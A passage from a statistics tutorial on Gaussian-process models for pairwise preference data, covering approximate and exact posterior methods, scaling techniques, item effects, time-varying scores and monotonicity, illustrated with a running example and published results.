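| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Boston Housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

With one width, the Gaussian process had the lower average error on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. Separate widths cut the error on Boston Housing from 12.9% to 10.4% but did not reduce it on the other datasets. On Pyrimidines the average error rose by about two points, probably because 100 pairs are too few to set 27 widths. BoTorch uses separate widths by default and puts a prior on each one to guard against this problem.

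These were regression datasets with a known number for every item, and those numbers determined which item won each pair. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover an ordering from features, but they provide little evidence of how well it works when human judges contradict themselves.

Another test used 201 medical documents that experts had graded for relevance to a query. The two methods made similar numbers of errors. The support vector machine's running time grew roughly as the number of training pairs to the power 2.2, so doubling the pairs made it take more than four times as long. The Gaussian process took about the same time regardless of the number of pairs, because the time for its main computation depends on the number of documents.

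### Nine models on the same prior

Two decades later, Benavoli and Azzimonti presented this model alongside eight others in their tutorial. All nine use Gaussian-process priors and differ mainly in the likelihood. The first five score *objects*, which are items with their own features. Models 6 to 8 score *labels*, a fixed set of alternatives whose scores change with the circumstances. For example, each tennis player can be a label whose score is a separate function of the date and the playing surface.

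| Model | Data | Assumption about the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistent preferences | Pairs of objects | Always picks the higher score |
| 2. Just noticeable difference | Pairs, with "can't tell" allowed | Sees no difference when the scores are within a threshold |
| 3. Probit errors | Pairs of objects | Errs more often when scores are close, independently each time |
| 4. Gaussian noise | Pairs of objects | Perceives each object with one fixed error, shared by all its comparisons |
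| 5. Probit as classification | Pairs of objects | Same as model 3, written with the difference kernel |
| 6. Thurstone | Rankings of labels | Perceives each label with Gaussian noise, then sorts |
| 7. Plackett-Luce | Rankings of labels | Picks the best label, then the best of the rest, and so on |
| 8. Paired comparison | Pairs of labels | Same as model 3, with one score function per label |
| 9. Choice functions | Subsets chosen from a set | Weighs several scores per object |

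Chu and Ghahramani's model for objects is model 3, apart from the factor √2, and their paper also introduced model 8. If the choices are consistent, model 3 becomes model 1 as σ approaches zero. In model 1, the data determine only the order of the scores, so the kernel's variance has no effect on the fit and Benavoli and Azzimonti set it to 1. In model 3 they can learn the variance, because the frequency of errors depends on how large the score differences are relative to the noise.

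The tutorial's example of Alice's preferred temperatures shows why the variances are useful. None of her first 19 answers involves 18 degrees, and model 1 leaves it uncertain whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. With 40 answers, her preference for 20 is almost certain, although the data still contain no direct comparison between the two.

Model 3 draws new noise for every comparison, while model 4 gives each item one error that all its comparisons share. If a smudged photocopy makes an essay look bad to every judge, for example, repeating the comparisons doesn't average that error away. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons in which each temperature had one fixed error. Model 3 fitted the errors as if they were real preferences and greatly underestimated the uncertainty, while model 4 accounted for them.

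They also tested whether learning scores predicts choices better than an ordinary classifier that predicts the winner directly from the features of both items. They simulated 130 choices between combinations of temperature and humidity. Model 5 predicted 95% of new choices correctly, against 86% for a Gaussian-process classifier with a standard kernel and 85% for a small neural network. However, the simulation generated choices from a single score function, as model 5 assumes.

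The tutorial's applications to real data are more varied:

- **Travel.** In 679 choices among train, plane, bus and car between Montreal and Toronto, model 3 predicted 84% of held-out choices with a linear score and 90% with a Gaussian kernel.
- **Tennis.** Model 8, trained on professional matches since 2022, picked 71.7% of first-round winners at the 2024 Australian Open and 72.4% at the French Open. Bookmakers' odds did exactly as well at both.
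- **Games consoles.** Model 7 predicted how 91 students would rank six gaming platforms. It put about 69% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%.
- **Ellipses.** A student picked favourites from sets of three ellipses by roundness and alignment, 160 times in all. Model 9 classified 84% of the ellipses correctly as chosen or rejected.
- **Films.** With 2.68 million pairs from 50 users and 650 films, model 8 reached an accuracy of 90%, against 71% for a standard recommendation method.

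The travel data also show why a short length-scale is not enough to establish that a feature matters to people. In the linear model, service frequency had an estimated weight of about zero, so it seemed irrelevant. With the Gaussian kernel, it had the shortest length-scale of the four features, 0.26, which suggests that scores respond most sharply to it. But cars have no timetable and appear in the data with a frequency of zero, so the kernel may be using this feature mainly to distinguish cars from the other modes of transport. A short length-scale shows that a feature helps to predict choices under that kernel, but not that travellers care about it.

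## Compute the Gaussian-process posterior accurately and at scale

The Laplace approximation gave every score and every lead in the running example a symmetric bell curve, but the true posterior is skewed. How much this matters depends mostly on the comparison results. The approximation is very good for a pair in which each item has beaten the other, and poor for an item that has never lost.

### How a comparison skews the prior

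Suppose one item has beaten another in their only comparison. Before the comparison, the winner's lead over the loser, h, had a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, in units where the noise in a judgment, √2 σ, equals 1. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the likelihood Φ(h), which is close to 1 when h is well above zero and close to 0 when h is well below. This removes most of the negative half of the prior and leaves the positive half almost unchanged, so the posterior has a short left tail and a long right tail. The cutoff near zero is gradual, with a width that depends on the noise. Without noise it would be sharp, and the posterior would be half of a Gaussian.

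No Gaussian has this shape, so each approximate method has to settle for some feature of it.

- **The Laplace approximation** matches the peak of the posterior and the curvature there.
- **Expectation propagation** replaces the factor Φ(h) for each comparison with a Gaussian factor. It takes out one of these factors, puts the true Φ(h) back in its place, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. It cycles through the comparisons until nothing changes.
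- **Variational inference** searches for the Gaussian q that maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. The bound is the sum over comparisons of the average of log Φ(h) under q, minus a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) for moving q away from the prior. It tends to give a q that is too narrow, because log Φ(h) punishes q heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none.
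- **Sampling** draws many sets of scores from the posterior itself and doesn't assume a shape. Its answers have random error, which shrinks as the number of draws grows.

The table gives the results for the single win.

| Method | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Central 95% interval | Probability that the winner's score is higher | Chance of winning again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.27 | 1.96 | −0.88 to 6.72 | 90% | 86% |
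| Laplace | 1.42 | 1.67 | −1.85 to 4.69 | 80% | 77% |
| Expectation propagation | 2.27 | 1.96 | −1.57 to 6.11 | 88% | 85% |
| Variational | 2.25 | 1.78 | −1.24 to 5.73 | 90% | 86% |

The Laplace approximation does worst because the peak lies well to the left of the mean. It gives a 2.5% probability that the lead exceeds 4.69, the top of its interval, but the true probability is about 12%. Expectation propagation gets the mean and standard deviation exactly right here, though this isn't guaranteed with more than one comparison. Its interval is still too far to the left.

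### When the error matters

More comparisons don't always help. The next table keeps the same prior and noise and changes only the record between the two items.

| Record | Exact lead (standard deviation) | Laplace lead (standard deviation) | Exact chance of winning again | Laplace chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 2.27 (1.96) | 1.42 (1.67) | 86% | 77% |
| 7 to 3 | 0.54 (0.42) | 0.51 (0.41) | 69% | 68% |
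| 10 to 0 | 3.37 (1.62) | 2.34 (1.17) | 98% | 94% |

With a 7 to 3 record, the wins cut off one side of the prior and the losses cut off the other, so the posterior is nearly symmetric. With a 10 to 0 record, only one side is cut off, and the Laplace approximation makes an upset more than three times as likely as it should be. In the running example, each item in every pair among A, B and C has beaten the other at least once, so the Laplace results should be close to the exact values.

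The Laplace approximation is more accurate when judgments are noisy. If the prior standard deviation of the lead were 0.5 instead of 3, a single comparison would tell us little, and the exact and Laplace chances of winning again would both be 56%. The approximation is therefore weakest when judges are consistent and each pair has only one or two comparisons, which is common.

It also depends on what the scores are for. All the methods agree on which item is ahead in these examples, so an analyst who only wants a ranking loses little. A program that picks an item because its score *might* be very high relies on the upper tail of the posterior, where the Laplace approximation is least accurate.

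### The exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process

With the normal link, the posterior has an exact formula. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) derived it for sorting single items into two classes, and *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) extended it to comparisons.

The idea is easiest to follow through the leads that the judge perceives. Let f be the list of n scores, with prior covariance Σ, and let W be a matrix with one row for each of the m comparisons, containing 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 elsewhere. The perceived leads are

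g = Wf + e

where e is independent noise with variance 1. Before the results are known, f and g are jointly Gaussian, and g has covariance

G = WΣWᵀ + I

The data consist of one fact about each perceived lead, namely that it was positive. The posterior is therefore the distribution of f given that every entry of g is positive, and its density is

N(f; 0, Σ) × Φ(z_1) × … × Φ(z_m) / P(every entry of g is positive)

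where N is the Gaussian density of the prior and z_c is the winner's score minus the loser's in comparison c. This is a *unified skew-normal* distribution. A *skew Gaussian process* is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of items have this form. With no comparisons it reduces to the ordinary Gaussian process.

The denominator is the exact evidence, which is the probability that m correlated normal variables are all positive. The chance that r beats s in a new comparison is this probability with the new result added to the data, divided by the probability without it. In the single-win example, the prior probability is 0.428 for two wins and 0.5 for one, which gives the 86% in the table.

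The probability has a standard formula for two comparisons, but with hundreds it has to be computed numerically. Benavoli and colleagues say that, except in special cases, direct calculation works only up to a few hundred observations, and they use sampling beyond that.

### Sample from the exact posterior

If the perceived leads were known numbers, finding the scores would be ordinary Gaussian-process regression. This gives a way to sample the score of any item x, where k lists its kernel values with the n compared items:

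1. Draw g from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance G, restricted to the region where every entry is positive.
2. Compute the regression estimate kᵀWᵀG⁻¹g.
3. Add a Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance k(x, x) − kᵀWᵀG⁻¹Wk.

The first step is the hard one, and Benavoli and colleagues use *linear elliptical slice sampling* for it. The method starts from a point inside the allowed region, draws a second point from the unrestricted distribution, and passes an ellipse through both. Simple formulas give the arcs of the ellipse that lie inside the region, and the method picks its next point at random from those arcs, so it never rejects a draw. By comparison, if we sampled from the unrestricted distribution and discarded the failures, only about one draw in a billion would have all the right signs for 30 independent comparisons. Successive draws from the slice sampler are correlated,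 so the analyst should check that the chain has run long enough.

The draws of g don't depend on x, so the same set can be reused for every new item. This is useful when a program has to evaluate thousands of candidates before choosing what to compare next.

Benavoli and colleagues give the exact method's running time as proportional to n³, the same as for an ordinary Gaussian process. But the method has to factorise the matrix G, which has a row for every comparison. In classification each item has one label, so G has as many rows as there are items. In the running example, however, G is 30 by 30, while the Laplace approximation works with a 3 by 3 matrix. With many comparisons per item, the exact method is therefore as slow as the pair form of the kernel fit.

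Choosing the kernel settings is also harder than predicting. To avoid computing the full evidence, Benavoli and colleagues split the comparisons into b random blocks and maximize a lower bound, the sum of the blocks' probabilities minus (b − 1). With a zero-mean prior, no block can have a probability above one half, so with two or more blocks the bound is never above zero and can't serve as an estimate of the evidence, which is always positive. Maximizing the bound only maximizes the sum of the blocks' probabilities. In their later tutorial, Benavoli and Azzimonti choose the settings with the Laplace approximation and use sampling only for the predictions, which seems the better default.

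The exact result also depends on the normal link. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that no such formula exists for the logistic link, so a Gaussian-process version of the Bradley-Terry model needs one of the Gaussian approximations or a general-purpose sampler.

### What the experiments found

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, tested the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and the exact method on a wavy function of one variable, cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2). They drew 25 random points between −2.6 and 2.6 and generated 45 random comparisons among them. All three methods used the same Gaussian kernel, with a length-scale of 0.33 and a variance of 50, to estimate the difference between each point's value and the best point's.

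The exact posterior was strongly skewed, and neither approximation matched it well. Across the examples, the Laplace approximation tended to understate the uncertainty, and expectation propagation tended to overstate it because a symmetric curve has to be wide to cover a long tail on one side. This test is hard for a Gaussian because a variance of 50 describes a judge who almost never errs, and 45 comparisons among 25 points leave most pairs uncompared.

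A second example in the same paper used direct measurements of a function on the left of its range and 30 comparisons on the right. The three methods gave the same result on the left, where the measurements made the posterior Gaussian, but different results on the right.

Better uncertainty estimates should help a program that searches for the best item by choosing its own comparisons. The cleanest test is in the 2021 paper, where Benavoli and colleagues searched for the maximum of the same wavy function. They held the kernel settings fixed, so the two programs differed only in how they computed the posterior. Each run started with 10 random comparisons and continued for 100 rounds, and was repeated 20 times with each of three rules for choosing the next point. The exact posterior led to better points on average under all three rules. The advantage was smaller for the rule that uses random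 draws from the posterior, perhaps because its randomness makes up for some of the missing uncertainty.

They also followed one search step by step, starting from seven comparisons and using a rule that favours points with a high upper limit. In the first round, the two posteriors led to almost the same point. From the second round on, the Laplace approximation led to the edge of the range, while the exact posterior led to a point very close to the true maximum.

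For these runs, the paper sets √2 σ to 1 and gives the kernel variance as 0.02, so no lead could have a prior standard deviation above 0.2. A posterior from so few comparisons would then be almost symmetric, but the paper reports a skewness of −1.3, about twice the size of that in the single-win example. The printed variance may be on a different scale. The comparison is still fair because both programs used the same settings, but it is hard to say what noise level it represents.

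Both papers also ran searches on six standard test functions with up to six variables. The exact method beat the Laplace approximation on all of them, and in the 2020 paper it also beat expectation propagation. In these searches each method selected its own kernel settings, so part of the gain may come from the settings. When Benavoli and colleagues replaced every fourth comparison with a direct measurement, the differences shrank, especially on functions of few variables.

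On classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 data points, Benavoli and colleagues found the Laplace approximation fastest. Their sampler became faster than expectation propagation at about 2,200 points. Ordinary elliptical slice sampling, which works on the scores directly, also became slower than their sampler, and beyond 2,500 points its chains had not converged after 3,100 draws. In the 2021 searches, however, the exact method took less time than the Laplace approximation. Those times also include repeatedly refitting the kernel settings.

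### Cut the cost with inducing points

All the methods described so far factorise a matrix with a row for each item or each comparison. With one row per item, the matrix for 10,000 items takes 800 megabytes of memory, which an ordinary computer can manage. For 100,000 items it takes 80 gigabytes, and factorising it takes a thousand times as long.

*Inducing points* replace the items with a much smaller set of M reference points. The model keeps a full posterior only for the function's values at those points and infers every other score from its prior relationship to them. Computation time grows in proportion to NM² + M³, where N is the number of items or comparisons.

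This loses detail between the inducing points. In the running example, suppose the only inducing points are at the feature values of A and C, 2 and 0. With a length-scale of 2, the function's values at these points account for 97% of the prior variance of B's score, but with a length-scale of 1 they account for only 65%. In the usual variational version, the other 35% remains as uncertainty about B's score however many comparisons are made. A function that changes quickly, or depends on many features, therefore needs many more inducing points.

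### Learn from a few comparisons at a time

Even with inducing points, the computation grows with the number of comparisons, which may be in the millions. The variational bound is a sum over comparisons minus a penalty, so the sum over a random batch, scaled up, is an unbiased estimate of the full sum. *Stochastic variational inference* updates the approximation using a small batch at each step, so the time per step doesn't depend on the size of the data set.

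Benavoli and Azzimonti fitted their film model to 2.68 million preferences this way. They used 800 inducing points and batches of 5,096 preferences, so one pass through the data took about 526 steps. Simpson and Gurevych use the same technique for their model of crowd workers, which a later section describes.

The method has the drawbacks of a Gaussian approximation. The analyst also has to choose a step size and decide when to stop, and the estimates fluctuate from batch to batch. The film model's accuracy shows that the method can predict well at this scale, but doesn't show how close its uncertainty is to that of the exact posterior, which nobody could compute for comparison.

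### Replace the kernel with random features

*Random features* approximate the kernel instead of the posterior. The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosine waves of different frequencies, so a random sample of J frequencies gives an estimate of it. Each item gets a sine and a cosine feature for every sampled frequency, and its score becomes a weighted sum of these 2J features. The model is then an ordinary probit or logistic regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of comparisons. (Reward models can use the last layer of a neural network in a similar way, with learned features in place of random ones.)

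The estimate improves slowly as frequencies are added. The true covariance between A and C is 0.14. With 100 frequencies, its estimate has a standard error of 0.07, and reducing that to 0.007 takes 10,000 frequencies. The model also becomes too confident about items unlike any it has compared once there are many more comparisons than features, because the data can then determine all the weights precisely. Inducing points are usually safer when the error bars matter, while random features are convenient for drawing whole score functions quickly.

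### Choose a method

The limits in the table are rough and assume one ordinary computer. An analyst with a small data set can check the choice of method by fitting the model with both the Laplace approximation and a sampler. If the predicted probabilities agree, the faster method is accurate enough.

| Items | Comparisons | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few thousand | Any number, with wins on both sides of most close pairs | Scores, rankings and choice probabilities | Laplace approximation |
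| Up to a few thousand | Few per item, or one-sided | Choice probabilities | Expectation propagation |
| Up to a few thousand | Up to about 4,000, normal link | Tail probabilities, or choosing the next comparison | Samples from the skew Gaussian process, with settings chosen by the Laplace evidence |
| Up to a few thousand | More than 4,000, or logistic link | Tail probabilities | General sampling of the scores, with long chains and convergence checks |
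| More than a few thousand | Up to millions | Predictions and rankings with approximate uncertainty | Inducing points with stochastic variational inference |
| More than a few thousand | Up to millions | Fast predictions, or draws of whole score functions | Random features, if the function is smooth and depends on few features |

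## Combine several kernels and item effects

A score can be modeled as a function of the item's features plus an item effect. The item effect allows different scores for two items with equal features, which a pure feature model can't separate. The function of the features still predicts a score for an item that nobody has compared, whereas free scores provide no basis for placing it.

### A score in three parts

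Let item i's score be

u_i = a_i + w x_i + g(x_i)

where a_i is the item effect, w x_i is a straight-line trend in the feature and g is a smooth function. Give each part its own independent Gaussian prior: variance τ² for every a_i, variance ω² for w, and a Gaussian kernel with variance s² and length-scale ℓ for g. The covariances of independent parts add, so the score is a Gaussian process with the kernel

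k(i, j) = τ² [i = j] + ω² x_i x_j + s² exp(−(x_i − x_j)² / (2ℓ²))

The bracket is 1 for an item with itself and 0 for any two different items, even if they have the same features. The rest of the fitting procedure stays the same. The linear term matters mostly for items far from the data, where g fades to zero but the linear trend continues.

A fitted score also splits into one part per kernel. Each part is the same weighted sum as before, with the same weights (observed minus expected wins), but it uses only its own kernel.

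### Item effects in the running example

This example uses the earlier Gaussian kernel, with unit variance and a length-scale of 1, leaves out the linear term, and adds item effects with variance 0.5. With the logistic link, A's weight becomes 0.51, so its item effect is 0.5 × 0.51, or 0.26. The parts in the table don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Smooth part | Item effect | Score | Score without item effects |
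|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| B | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| C | −0.38 | −0.17 | −0.55 | −0.57 |
| E | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

A's score rises because the wider prior shrinks it less. E's score falls because the model now attributes part of A's success to A alone, and that part doesn't raise E's score.

The uncertainty changes more. Without item effects, E's lead over B was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and E had a 95% probability of being the better item. With them, the lead is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and the probability is 64%. The earlier confidence came from assuming that judges care only about the feature.

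Suppose judges now compare E with B ten times, and E loses seven. The model without item effects still gives E about a 56% chance of winning the next comparison, because a smooth function can't easily dip between A and B. With item effects, E's chance drops to about 39%.

Suppose a new item is compared with items of similar strength whose scores are well known. After n comparisons, its score has moved roughly a fraction n/(n + 4/τ²) of the way from the feature-based prediction to the score estimated from its comparisons alone. With τ² = 0.5, eight comparisons move it halfway and 72 move it nine tenths of the way.

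Thirty comparisons among three items are too few to show whether item effects are needed. Adding item effects lowers the evidence from 2.9 to 1.9, which slightly favors the simpler model. With only three items, a wiggle in g can explain much the same results as three item effects.

### Learn the weights of several kernels

The variances τ², ω² and s² are the weights of three kernels. *Multiple kernel learning* learns a non-negative weight for each kernel in a long list of candidates. One can choose the weights by maximising the evidence, or add a penalty that drives many of them to zero.

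Gao, Tao and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Rank for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, took the second route to predict how good a distorted photograph looks. They described each image with 84 numbers in eight groups, such as the variances of its fine detail at several scales. They used five Gaussian kernels of different widths for each group and five more for all 84 numbers together, 45 in total. The classifier was trained on up to 2,000 pairs. To score a new image, they used the classifier to compare it with every training image and counted its predicted wins. They needed this count because the kernels act on feature differences in a way that allows the predicted preferences to form cycles, so the classifier does not compute a score for each image.

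The test database has 808 images made from 29 undistorted originals. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted scores and human ratings.

| Originals used for training | 45 kernels, pairs | One kernel, pairs | 45 kernels, numerical ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.938 |
| 20 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.946 |

Using several kernels helped most when there were few training images. Learning from pairs worked almost as well as learning from ratings, even though with 20 originals the pairs were only 1.3% of all those possible. However, Gao and colleagues derived the result for each pair from existing ratings rather than asking judges to compare the images, and they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by more than 10 points, which removed the hard cases. They also found that adding images helped more than adding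 pairs. Training on 500 pairs from 20 originals worked much better than training on 2,000 pairs from five.

Two thousand pairs can support 45 weights with a suitable penalty, but the thirty comparisons in the running example can't. A, B and C have only two independent score differences, so 45 weights would mostly reflect chance. The number of unknowns also grows quickly if each item has its own weight for every feature. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) describes such a model, in which the items are recommendation algorithms and the features are characteristics of a dataset. The model has n(d + 1) parameters for n algorithms and d characteristics, so 20 algorithms and 10 characteristics need 220. The paper warns that the model tends to overfit to a single overall ranking in which the characteristics hardly matter.

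### Scores that change over time

A kernel can also compare dates. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser, 2019) models each competitor's score as a Gaussian process over time. A constant kernel represents ability that never changes, which is an item effect. A second kernel, added to the first, represents changes in form. For example, the Matérn 1/2 kernel gives jagged fluctuations that keep returning to the competitor's average, while the Wiener kernel gives a random walk that can drift away permanently.

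They chose the kernels by the evidence on the first 70% of matches in each sport and tested predictions on the rest. The table gives the held-out loss, measured as in the length-scale test, so lower is better.

| Sport | Fixed scores | Elo | Gaussian process | Best kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.552 | Straight line + Wiener |
| Basketball | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.630 | Constant + Matérn 1/2 |
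| Football | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.926 | Constant + Matérn 1/2 |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.026 | Constant + Wiener |

For basketball, fixed scores predict barely better than guessing, which would give a log loss of 0.693. For football, fixed scores beat Elo, and the flexible model improves on them only a little. The fitted timescale of change was 1.75 years for basketball teams and 7.47 years for tennis players.

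An ordinary Gaussian process would be far too slow for millions of matches. Maystre and colleagues rewrite each kernel as a small set of numbers that evolve from one match to the next, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of matches. On more than seven million chess games, one pass took slightly over five seconds with 16 parallel threads.

Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, instead use a kernel to weight the comparisons. To estimate the scores at time t, they give less weight to wins further in time from t, then fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted counts. Suppose X beat Y in 2020 and lost to Y in 2022. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of one year, the 2020 estimate uses a weight of 1 for the win and exp(−2), or about 0.14, for the loss, so X's score is 2 higher than Y's. In the 2021 estimate,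 their scores are equal because both results have the same weight.

Ford's condition now applies to the weighted counts. Because every result keeps some weight, a competitor who sat out a season can still get a score for that season. But the error shrinks more slowly than it does for fixed scores. Under an even schedule, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four.

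### What a feature can take credit for

When a model has both free scores and features, the comparisons alone don't determine how much of a score difference comes from each. In the running example, all three rows below give A, B and C the same score differences, and therefore the same likelihood. The last column is the feature's contribution to E's score, relative to the average of the other three.

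| Feature weight | Item effects of A, B and C | Feature's contribution for E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74, −0.15, −0.59 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.07, −0.15, 0.07 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 1.74, −0.15, −1.59 | −0.50 |

Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, choose the middle row. They require the item effects to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature, so the model attributes to the features everything that a straight line can explain. This convention is sensible for predicting new items, but it doesn't show that a feature causes wins. If expensive restaurants tend to have better cooks, the coefficient on price will include the effect of the cooking.

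The constraint also leaves only n − d − 1 independent patterns of item effects for n items and d features. With three items and one feature, one pattern remains, in which A and C have the same effect and B's effect is −2 times that. With two independent features, none would remain.

Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that adding fixed features to a model that already has free scores never improves its maximum likelihood. One can fit Bradley-Terry first and then regress its scores on the features. The benefit of the features is therefore in predicting new items, and a test on held-out items can measure it.

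The Gaussian-process version uses its prior to divide each score between a smooth curve and an item effect. No number of further comparisons among A, B and C would show whether that division is right. Adding more items would help, because the spread of their scores around the curve indicates how large the item effects are.

Other features vary from one comparison to the next. The standard example is home advantage, where a covariate is 1 for the home team and 0 for its opponent, and its coefficient is the boost to the home team's score. For one such covariate, Dong and colleagues give a check that takes three items that have all been compared with each other and adds up the differences in the covariate around the triangle.

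- If A hosts B, B hosts C and C hosts A, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any sum other than zero means that the data can determine the effect.
- If A hosts both B and C, who meet on neutral ground, the sum is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If these are the only matches, home advantage is indistinguishable from A being a better team.
- For a fixed feature, the sum is always zero. In the running example it is (2 − 1) + (1 − 0) + (0 − 2).

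A return match at the other team's ground also separates home advantage from ability. For the same reason, a study of essays should vary which essay the judge sees first. The general test is whether a matrix combining the comparison graph with the covariate differences has rank n + d − 1, where d now counts the varying covariates. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) states an equivalent condition.

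A feature's effect can't always be estimated, even if the feature varies over time. The age difference between two tennis players stays the same as they get older, so their free scores can absorb a straight-line effect of age. A curved effect, such as a peak at 25, can be estimated.

The gains from such covariates can be large. In Maystre and colleagues' experiments, adding home advantage cut the loss on football from 0.926 to 0.900, a much bigger improvement than they got from letting scores change over time. Accounting for which player moves first in chess cut the loss from 1.026 to 1.019.

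Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, replace the linear effect with a neural network. They prove that the data can determine both the item effects and the function if the comparison graph is connected, the function is continuous and averages zero, and the covariates vary independently over their whole range from one comparison to the next. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the error is

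N^(−β/(2β + d)) + √(n/N)

for N comparisons, n items, d covariates and a function of smoothness β. The first term comes from learning the function and the second from learning the item effects. With 100 items and β = d = 2, the second term is larger until there are about a million comparisons, so the item effects are the bottleneck for most data sets of that size. The bound applies to the best possible fit, which training a neural network may not find.

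### When a win lowers the winner's score

Intuitively, a win should raise the winner's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls a model *monotone* if a win always does so. Bradley-Terry with a Gaussian prior on free scores is monotone, but many models that generalise from features are not.

Their simplest counterexample has two items with values 1 and 2 on the same feature, so the items' scores are w and 2w. If the first item beats the second, the fit lowers w, and both scores fall. The winner now trails the loser by less, but it has also fallen relative to a third item whose score doesn't depend on w.

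A further win of r over s changes r's score in proportion to V_rr − V_rs, where V is the posterior covariance matrix from the Laplace approximation. The win therefore lowers r's score if r's variance is smaller than its covariance with s.

Even the Gaussian kernel can fail this test. Suppose A and C in the running example had split 100 comparisons evenly and there were no other data. Those results would reduce A's variance to 0.58 but leave its covariance with B at 0.61. If A then beat B ten times, A's score would fall from 0 to −0.08, and B's would fall to −1.07. B's losses lower the scores of the whole neighbourhood, and A can't rise much on its own because the earlier results tie its score to C's. An item with no comparisons and a very different feature value would still score 0, so it would rank above A.

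Adding item effects fixes this example. With an item-effect variance of 0.5, A's variance stays above its covariance with B, and the ten wins raise A's score to 0.34.

These models always provide the weaker guarantee that a win never reduces the winner's lead over the loser. The lead changes in proportion to its posterior variance, which can't be negative. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) proves a local version of this guarantee for a much wider class, including direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on preferences.

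### Diffusion priors

To guarantee that the winner's own score rises, Fageot and colleagues add a penalty for score gaps between similar items:

½ × sum over pairs of m_ij (u_i − u_j)²

Here m_ij is a nonnegative similarity that the analyst chooses. They call this a *diffusion prior*, by analogy with heat. Each comparison pumps heat from the loser to the winner, and the heat then spreads between similar items.

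The simplest safe model has one free score per item, the usual Gaussian prior and this penalty. It is monotone for any similarities and any results, and it can still score new items. For example, if a new item E has a similarity of 1 to both A and B and a unit-variance prior, its score is (u_A + u_B)/3.

Let K be the kernel matrix of the items. When scores also depend on features, the guarantee holds if, for every λ > 0, the inverse of K + λI has no positive off-diagonal entries and each of its rows has a positive sum. The Gaussian kernel for A, B and C meets this condition only if we add item effects with a variance of at least 1.72. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why a variance of 0.5 was enough in the example above.

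If each item belongs to exactly one category, an extra win never lowers the winner's score. This holds, for instance, when a video's score is the sum of an effect for its channel and an effect of its own. Adding the kernels for two overlapping sets of categories can break this property, even if each kernel has it alone. Suppose items 1 and 2 share a channel, items 2 and 3 share a topic, and the model has no separate item effects. If each pair has been compared four times, with two wins for each item, one more win for item 1 over item 2 lowers item 1's score. Fageot and colleagues prove that a large enough item effect restores the property for any given set of comparisons. In this example, a variance of 0.5 is enough.

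One weakness of their definition is that it depends on where the scores' zero is set. Recoding the features of A, B and C as 1, 0 and −1 makes the straight-line model monotone, even though a win for B over A still reduces B's lead over C. Models that meet the diffusion condition avoid this problem too, because heat enters only at the winner and so no other item can warm up more than the winner does.

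In simulations with random features, Fageot and colleagues found that models were usually monotone when there were many features per item and rarely when there were many items per feature. Adding item effects made monotonicity much more common. With 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model with both item effects and features had lower error than either part alone. It matched item effects alone when there were few features and features alone when there were many. In another test with 20 items in ten categories, knowing the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy. The simulated judges gave graded answers between −1 and 1, which carry more information than a plain choice, and the simulated scores were generated from the same combined model that had the lowest error.

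## Estimate scores when the link function is unknown

Every model so far has used a link function chosen in advance, usually the logistic or normal one. Those two curves are nearly the same once rescaled, but the true link can differ from both. For example, if judges click at random in one comparison out of ten, even the weakest item wins at least 5% of the time, whereas under the logistic link its probability of winning can approach zero.

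### What a wrong link damages

Suppose that three items have scores of 3, 1 and 0, and that the difference between the two noises in a judgment follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier than those of the normal. The true link is then ½ + arctan(lead)/π. With an unlimited and equal number of comparisons for every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gives these results:

| Pair | True lead | True chance of winning | Fitted lead | Fitted chance |
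|---|---|---|---|---|
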